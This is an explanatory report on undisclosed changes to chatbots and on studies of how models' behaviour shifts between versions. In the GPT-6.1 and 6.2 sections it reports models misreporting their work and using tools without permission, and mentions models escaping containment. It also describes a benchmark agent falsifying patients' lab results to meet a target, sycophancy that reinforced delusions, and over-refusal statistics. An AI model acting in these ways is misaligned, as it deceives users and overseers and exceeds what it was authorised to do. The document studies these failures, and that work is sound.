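Some critics thought the problem extended beyond one bad release. According to Fast Feed's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned that tuning models to please people can produce dangerous behaviour. Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, raised a similar concern about systems that agree with users whatever the context. Announcing every update with better release notes would not resolve either concern, because a company that trains its models on what users like will still be tempted to make them too agreeable.

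In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user argued that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to flatter people so that they would stay longer and eventually pay. The user had no inside evidence, and the mechanism OpenAI described would produce flattery without anyone intending it. There is still a real conflict of interest, because a company can profit from a model that people enjoy even when it gives them bad advice, and OpenAI treated usage patterns in its A/B tests as one sign of success.

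The same user asked when people would get "an actual understanding of the day-to-day difference in the model", and complained that a post on Twitter was not enough. This complaint is harder to dismiss, because anyone relying on ChatGPT for advice that weekend had no document explaining why its advice had changed.

Willison had called OpenAI's short explanation relatively thin, but he was delighted with the long one and compared it to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service outage. The long explanation deserves much of that praise. A week after the rollout, OpenAI had gone beyond an apology: it had described its review process step by step, admitted that it had overridden some of its own experts, and named the test it should have had.

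The account is OpenAI's own description of its conduct. It includes no test scores and does not give the size or length of the A/B test. Outsiders could not test the flattering version in ChatGPT after the company withdrew it.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did next

OpenAI's most important promise was to formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its other evaluations. In some cases it planned to let volunteers try a model before launch, in an "alpha" phase. It said it would let users choose among default personalities and would try to explain updates in advance, including subtle ones, with a list of known limitations.

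Outsiders were able to check OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy fairly soon. In August 2025 OpenAI included results from such tests in GPT-5's system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's risks and how it tested them.

OpenAI's record on announcements is weaker. It now publishes notes on many incremental changes to ChatGPT, an improvement on the April 2025 update, which it chose not to announce. But neither its March 2026 notice about GPT-5.3 Instant nor its changelog entries for "chat-latest" warned of side effects, so someone worried about a repeat of April 2025 would learn little from them.

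The clearest test of the promise to block launches came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. It was supposed to handle complex tasks with less human supervision than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

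The reasons concerned the model's behaviour. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It was worse at staying within the limits users had authorised and at reporting its work back to them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it hid what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services without permission. For instance, a user might ask such a model to draft an email and find that it had sent it.

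CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model, though some descriptions of the episode could suggest a delay. The company went on releasing other models, and the next day Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, covered the launch of a cheaper one from the same generation.

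OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, because users liked it. In September 2026 it gave up a more capable model because of how it behaved, even though it could have announced the model at its annual developer conference soon afterward. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had listed deception among the concerns that would block a release, so the 2026 decision is good evidence that this promise had some effect.

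The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence about ordinary chat updates, because Astra was a major new model that could act on a user's behalf and OpenAI was already under pressure. Since July, as Kanchwala recounts, two of its models had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face's platform, and another had got into an Australian health database. A slightly more flattering version of a chat model would attract far less attention inside the company. OpenAI may have quietly stopped some updates of that kind, but it has little reason to publicise them, so outsiders can't count them.

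Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes one of their weaknesses in a section on "blocker deception". The two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. For example, a model asked to check ten contracts might report that the job is finished without mentioning the two it couldn't open.

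Reporting work accurately was also one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The published descriptions don't show whether OpenAI used the same test for both models or how the scores compared, so GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than the model OpenAI cancelled. Still, OpenAI released a model that did worse than its predecessor on a form of honesty. That doesn't clearly break the 2025 promise, which named the kinds of behaviour that could block a launch but didn't say how bad they would have to be. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can say in advance which regressions it will accept.

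The company did disclose this fault, as it had promised to do with known limitations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company for also reporting plainly that the models had become easier to jailbreak, a problem it partly fixed before release. But Mowshowitz already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned, and was not much reassured that its successor had similar scores. Disclosure lets customers prepare for a fault, for instance by having someone check the model's reports, and ChatGPT's users had no chance to prepare in April 2025.

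OpenAI still decides for itself whether to block a launch. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), on the site Drudge Retort, includes a post by US Senator Chris Van Hollen. He welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that, without mandatory safety and testing standards, the public was trusting AI companies to do the right thing. He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to key questions about it.

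## Which other unannounced changes have providers admitted?

OpenAI's April 2025 update gave GPT-4o new weights. In most of the other cases that providers have admitted, they kept the weights and changed something else, such as a server's software, a line in the system prompt or a default setting. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all publicly explained such changes, usually after users complained.

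### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

In April 2024, some users thought that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, so the company saw no way for the model to drift (Willison, 2024). His argument depended on every server behaving the same way, but in August 2025 some behaved differently.

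McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, describes three faults that overlapped in the summer of 2025. At the time, Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needed its own software adjustments.

The earliest was a routing fault. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once, and from 5 August its router mistakenly sent them about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too, so the fault could affect one user repeatedly and another not at all. About 30% of Claude Code users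 had at least one message misrouted. The fault was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use Google chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese character, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The misconfiguration corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

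At almost the same time, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each token, which used a faster, approximate method to find the highest-scoring candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. After "The capital of France is", for example, the software could lose "Paris" and have to pick another token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

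Anthropic's first public explanation covered only part of the problem. On 30 August, Willison (2025) reported in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic had admitted that a faulty software rollout, which it had already reversed, had affected some Opus 4.1 requests for 56.5 hours. The routing fault peaked the next day.

By then developers were sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving money or had secretly swapped the models. They were right that quality had dropped, as the news site The Decoder reported, but Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it find the bugs.

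Anthropic's own tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often still reaches a good final answer after an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic corrected the router on 4 September and finished installing the fix two weeks later. It also replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient, and promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the servers handling real traffic.

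InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes engineer Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. A test comparing the approximate method with the exact one might have exposed the missing tokens, although the bug was so erratic that the test could have passed anyway.

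### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so anyone can see its failures. In 2025 xAI blamed three embarrassing episodes on changes to the bot's instructions.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's publicly visible system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and the company removed it once people pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reports that he also described the employee as a former OpenAI worker who hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. This description doesn't explain why one person could change the instructions for every user without approval.

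In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and the chatbot began replying to harmless questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. xAI called the change unauthorised and gave its exact time, but Gizmodo noted that it was still unknown who had made it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its code review and promised new checks on what employees could do. It also put Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, The Decoder (2025) reported.

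The July failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when a software update by xAI restored some instructions to Grok that the company had stopped using. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

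On 9 July, Musk first attributed the problem to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". The company later traced it to the old instructions, removed the code containing them and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Open prompts helped in February, when users could read the offending line. They are less useful against a fault like July's. If faulty code adds instructions from somewhere else, the published prompt can look fine while the model receives a different one.

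### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of the programming tool Claude Code complained for weeks in March and April 2026 that it had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the tool appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced this change, explaining it in a message inside the tool. Users could switch back, and Anthropic redesigned the tool to make the setting easier to find, but most stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

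A bug introduced on 26 March was harder to find. Claude's earlier reasoning, including its reasons for particular edits, normally stays in a session's history. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic decided to clear this reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. But the software kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

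The bug also kept Anthropic's servers from reusing text they had already processed, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug before release. After release, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. When it later gave the faulty code and the related code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

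On 16 April Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool uses, and 100 words in a final answer unless the task required detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but when the company investigated the complaints with a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

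According to Anthropic, the changes did not affect the API, so a company sending its own requests to Opus 4.6 would have seen no difference. A programmer using the same model in Claude Code could have run into all three problems. The changes also reached Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits on 23 April. It promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version.

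Anthropic also repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is fair as a description of the models themselves, but it deliberately lowered the default, accepting slightly weaker answers in return for speed. It had a sensible reason and told users. Still, it may not matter much to someone trying to finish a piece of code whether the model is weaker or is the same model set to reason less.

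### ChatGPT's safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. On 27 September, users reported that ChatGPT was already sending some of their messages to a model they had not chosen. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by an independent user, gives the model's name as "gpt-5-chat-safety" and cites technical data from the service as evidence.

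OpenAI confirmed the routing the next day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had started testing a safety router. The system might send a message that touched on a sensitive or emotional topic to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, then return to the user's chosen model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

OpenAI had announced a plan, but users could not easily tell when it had started or which messages it affected. The plan also covered more than they might have expected. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented it as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than emotional subjects in general.

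Paying subscribers were especially angry because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for them a month earlier, after protests. They could select GPT-4o and still get an answer from another model, and they could not turn the routing off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

OpenAI had a good reason to want more careful answers for people in distress, particularly after an update had encouraged some users' worst ideas. But it could have sent the same messages to the same model and shown a small label. Although a label might feel cold to somebody in a crisis, it would be better to word it kindly than to make people ask which model answered.

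### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent requests flagged by the model's biology and cybersecurity filters to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user. Fable 5 would still answer requests about some work on advanced AI, including building systems to train large models and designing AI chips. But Anthropic would alter these requests or the model's internal workings to make the answers less useful, without telling the user.

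The company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the paragraph at length. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations had sent only average amounts of traffic, nearly a third of their requests could have been affected. Large AI companies probably send far more than average, which would make the affected share of their requests smaller.

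Fable 5 was a new model and Anthropic had published the policy, so this differed from the usual silent update. But users had a similar problem, because when they received a poor answer, they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened it on purpose.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting this work and for hiding the limits. According to its *System Card* (2026), it limited the work to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson also cited national security, saying that foreign adversaries should not be able to use Claude to improve their chips. The limits would also have protected Anthropic's business, since its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

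*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. After each refusal, they know to try another wording, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, catch very few harmless requests and release the model sooner.

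Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. He thought AI would keep advancing while power became more concentrated in one company.

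Some critics objected to Anthropic's hidden limits but accepted its visible filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but within the company's rights.

The hidden safeguards could also have spoiled research, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports concerns about academic benchmarking. A university team could test Fable 5 on code for training models, get a low score and publish it as a measure of the model's ability, without knowing that a safeguard had lowered it. Users also couldn't report that a safeguard had blocked harmless work if they didn't know it was there, so outsiders had no good way to check Anthropic's claim that this rarely happened.

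Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, the day after release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, while API customers would get a refusal with a reason. On 11 June it rewrote the system card to match. Anthropic warned that, while it refined the visible filters, they might catch more harmless requests. The restriction on AI development stayed in place, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether.

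### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Change | Layer | How long it lasted | Who raised it | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | Routing | 30 days | Users | Fixed the router |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers, 2025 | Server configuration | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | Users | Rolled back |
| Likely tokens missing from Claude's choices, 2025 | Token selection | About 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | Users | Rolled back, then changed the method |
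| Grok told to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | Not published | Users who read the prompt | Removed the instruction |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | System prompt | Less than two days | Users | Reversed the change and published prompts |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Code supplying instructions | 16 hours | Not stated, but the posts were public | Disabled the bot and removed old code |
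| ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025 | Routing | Still in use in some form | Users | Confirmed it and kept it |
| Claude Code's lower effort, 2026 | Default setting | 34 days | Anthropic announced it; users objected | Restored the old default |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | Product software | 15 days | Users | Fixed the bug |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | System prompt | 4 days | Users, then a broader internal test | Removed the limit |
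| Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | Safeguards | Reversal announced after a day | Readers of the system card | Made the limits visible |

Grok's failures in May and July ended within hours or days because the bot posted them in public and they were clearly not normal answers. One screenshot of a chatbot praising Hitler is enough to show that something is wrong. The Claude faults lasted longer, partly because each bad answer looked ordinary. A user whose chatbot forgets why it edited a file may assume that the lapse was a one-off or that the request was unclear.

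In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Users send far more varied requests than a company can put in a test set, and do things testers may not think of, such as leaving a session open over lunch. But their complaints are hard to use. Willison observed in 2025 that reports of declining quality often prove unfounded, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the Claude Code complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

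Overlapping changes made this worse. In 2025, different Claude models failed in different ways on different dates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. In 2026, the bug that deleted reasoning began while users were already complaining about the lower effort setting. Restoring the setting on 7 April could not have stopped the reports of forgetfulness, because the bug remained for another three days. Between 4 March and 20 April, Claude Code had only about six days without any of the three problems. A user who compared its work from one week to the next would often have been comparing two impaired versions.

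### Why admitted cases are a biased sample

Providers mostly explain changes that people have already noticed. If an update made a model slightly worse at translating Welsh contracts, few users would notice and complain, and the provider might never look for the cause. People are also less likely to report a change they enjoy. If GPT-4o's flattery had been milder, users might have liked it and nobody might have investigated.

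Anthropic appears in the table more than any other company, partly because it published two long technical accounts. Google does not appear, but that is very weak evidence about how often its models change. A company that explains its faults in detail will look less reliable than one that says nothing, which gives other companies a reason to stay quiet.

The explanations are also hard to check. A provider loses less by admitting that a compiler had a bug or an employee acted without authorisation than by admitting that it made answers worse to save money. Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality when demand is high may well be true, but outsiders have only the company's word for it.

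There is also a bias in the other direction, because users and journalists pay most attention to dramatic failures. The typical unannounced change is probably much milder than the ones in the table, and some changes surely improve the model. To learn how often such changes do harm, researchers would need a record of all of them, including those nobody noticed.

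## How much does a model's behaviour change from one version to the next?

Researchers can put the same questions to two named versions of a model and compare the answers, though they can't study a change that left no record. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. GPT-4's results changed a lot, with some improving and others getting worse.

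| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs without editing and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
| Answers opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answers sensitive questions it should decline | 21% | 5% |
| Answers questions that need several facts from Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

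Both versions had their own names in OpenAI's API, so a developer who had pinned the March snapshot would have seen none of these changes. The results show how much a model's behaviour changed between two releases, and are not evidence that OpenAI altered a snapshot.

The prime number test had 1,000 questions, half of them about primes, and the prompts included an instruction to think step by step. The March version usually wrote out its working, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its answers averaged about four characters, the length of "[No]". It called 98.7% of the numbers composite (not prime). Half of them were composite, so its accuracy was about 50%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

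For the coding test, the team sent GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic checker. The June version had started putting triple quotation marks around its code, probably so that chat apps would display it neatly, and the checker could not run the result. Once the team removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version's score stayed at 52%.

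### Lost abilities and changed habits

In the first version of the study, from July 2023, all 500 numbers in the test were prime. GPT-4's score on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the right answer to every question was yes. A model that always gave the same answer would score 100% if that answer was "prime" and 0% if it was "composite".

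They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite. They thought neither version could really tell whether a number was prime. The March version would list all the divisors it needed to check, then give an answer without checking them.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. These composites were very different from the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used, which may explain how a model that seemed to always guess prime could score 84%. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and about 95% have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor that small. The March version could apparently recognise that 16,450 is even, which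 is much easier than testing whether a number is prime.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in the long first training run, from its behaviour, which post-training can alter cheaply and often. The coding result shows the difference. By June GPT-4 had become better at programming, but it had also started adding quotation marks to its output that broke other people's software. A developer could remove the marks with a line of code, but no such fix would have helped if GPT-4 had lost the ability to program. So it is worth rewording the prompt or cleaning up the output before concluding that a new version can't do something.

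The distinction would have mattered little to a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, because its success rate would still have dropped from about half to a tenth overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that changes in behaviour make it hard to build reliable products on an API. They reject a reading of the study that was popular at the time, that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money. Zaharia confirmed that the team was not suggesting that.

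### When the average improves and some answers get worse

Suppose a bank tests its help desk on 100 tasks. The old model completes 80 of them and the new one completes 85. The new model completes 12 tasks that the old one failed, but it fails 7 that the old one completed. The help desk is now worse for customers who depended on those 7 tasks.

The change in the average is the number of tasks gained minus the number lost, here 12 − 7 = 5. The same improvement could come from 5 gains and no losses or from 20 gains and 15 losses. Researchers call a right answer that turns wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of tasks, which is 7% in this example. As a share of the tasks the old version got right, the loss is nearly 9%.

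Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured how often answers changed between right and wrong across versions of several families of models with downloadable weights. They trained a small add-on for a particular task in the same way for each old and new version, then compared the answers one by one. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, 10.27% of answers went from right to wrong between Llama 1 and Llama 2. Slightly more went from wrong to right, so the overall score rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%.

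Answers generally flipped from right to wrong less often when the new version was much better. Phi-2 beat Phi-1.5 by about eight points on the same test, and only 3.09% of answers flipped to wrong. But a large gain did not always keep flips rare. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 raised the score from 24.45% to 33.09%, yet it failed about a third of the problems Llama 1 had solved, which was 8.49% of all the problems.

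To reduce negative flips, Echterhoff and colleagues also trained the new version's add-on further, pulling it towards the old version's predictions wherever the new version got the next token wrong. This cut negative flips in the Llama language test by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The method requires access to the weights, so a provider could try something similar but its customers couldn't.

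Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, asked five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family to label online comments as toxic or harmless. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update and tested it with four prompts on two sets of comments, for a total of 80 comparisons. The newer model was less accurate in 47 of them. It was more accurate in the other 33, but in 29 of those it still got at least one comment wrong that the older model had labelled correctly. Across all the updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong.

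A prompt that suited one version could be a poor choice for the next. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on general internet comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. Developers who used the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" were moved to the newer snapshot without changing anything, and whether their product improved depended partly on the prompt they used.

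Ordinary randomness doesn't explain most of these regressions. When Ma and colleagues gave a model each comment 20 times, 63.8% of the regressions involved comments that it labelled the same way every time. In the second set of comments, from discussions on GitHub, 42.5% of the discussions were toxic, but they accounted for 90% of the regressions, so a moderation tool using the newer version would let through abuse it used to catch.

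The models are now old. Accuracy was also a poor measure for the general comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model scored with any prompt. But the team got similar results with a second measure that gives more weight to finding toxic comments.

### Are newer versions safer?

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested whether each new version of a model is at least as safe as the one before, as many people expect. They focused on chatbots that encourage delusions, a problem the GPT-4o episode had made prominent. They collected 589 conversation histories from 18 people who said they had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots, gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had another model judge its reply.

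GPT-4 Turbo showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 32.3% of its replies. The figure was about 50% for its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also much more likely to discourage a user from harming themselves or others, at 63.2% compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's models eventually got much better, but a company that upgraded from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o would have been worse off in this respect for quite a while. These rates are far higher than they would be in everyday use because the conversations were deliberately chosen from ones that had gone badly.

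A model's behaviour can also change a great deal while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias for the version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, in 20-turn conversations with a model playing a troubled or conspiracy-minded user. It compared the results from October 2025 with those of an August test that used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back, but by October the ratio had reversed.

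Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the GPT-4o alias behaved much the same in both months, and a change in the test itself would probably have shifted its results too. "GPT-5" was also an alias, so the provider had not promised to keep the same model behind it. Still, a safety report on "GPT-5" from August could have been badly out of date by October.

The October tests also compared the API with the ChatGPT app, where most people have such conversations. GPT-4o was nearly twice as harmful through the API, and the app's version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI describes these aliases as a way to test the chat models, but someone who relied on them would have misjudged what ChatGPT's users were seeing.

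Safety also matters when a model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach its target by breaking a rule. In one, it has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or edit the other patients' laboratory results. One model edited the results, claiming the originals looked like data entry errors.

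The team compared current models with their predecessors in nine product families. The rate of serious violations fell in five and rose in four, although some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs.

Studies of harmful requests disagree about individual companies. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 prompts, written by professionals to provoke harmful answers, to four models and later to their successors. Harmful answers became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, and somewhat less common in the Pixtral and Qwen families. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused much less often. A model that refuses nearly everything rarely gives harmful answers, so some of the increase may be a side effect of making the models more useful.

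By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that newer Claude and GPT models consistently produced fewer violations. Its scenarios involve controlling a robot that looks after patients, and a model can improve at those while becoming easier to trick with a cleverly written prompt.

Refusals are more consistent across versions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that they varied less between generations of one model family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%. A customer who stays with one developer can therefore expect a new version to be about as cautious as the old one, but should still check the kinds of request that matter most to them.

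### How small a shift can a test detect?

A model's answers vary from run to run, so two tests of an unchanged model will also disagree. Chen and colleagues checked for this in their opinion survey. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers changed, but when they asked the same version twice, only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June) changed. Most of the shift therefore came from the change of version. Few other studies include such a check, but Kaplan (2026) built a method around it in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

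Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown and not seeking more power than a task needs. The method borrows from how laboratories check a scale. They weigh the same object twice to see whether the readings agree, then weigh an object of known weight.

Kaplan asked each model every question twice. The main questions covered self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, with 30 questions on each subject in six wordings. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points even though nothing had changed. Moving a model to a different server could shift the result by up to about 3 points.

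To create a known change to measure, Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. Kaplan varied the share of answers containing subtly harmful advice from none to all, then compared each resulting model with one trained only on good advice. This separated the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of extra training.

The main tests could reliably detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the subject. Halving the smallest detectable shift would take four times as many questions. Rare behaviour requires much larger samples. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Many published comparisons use far fewer, so "no change detected" is often only weak evidence that the behaviour stayed the same.

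Kaplan's most surprising result came from switching off Qwen's reasoning, the text it generates before answering. The table shows how much less often Qwen gave the acceptable answer on self-interest than after training on good advice alone. Drops of less than 5 points could be noise.

| Share of harmful training answers | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
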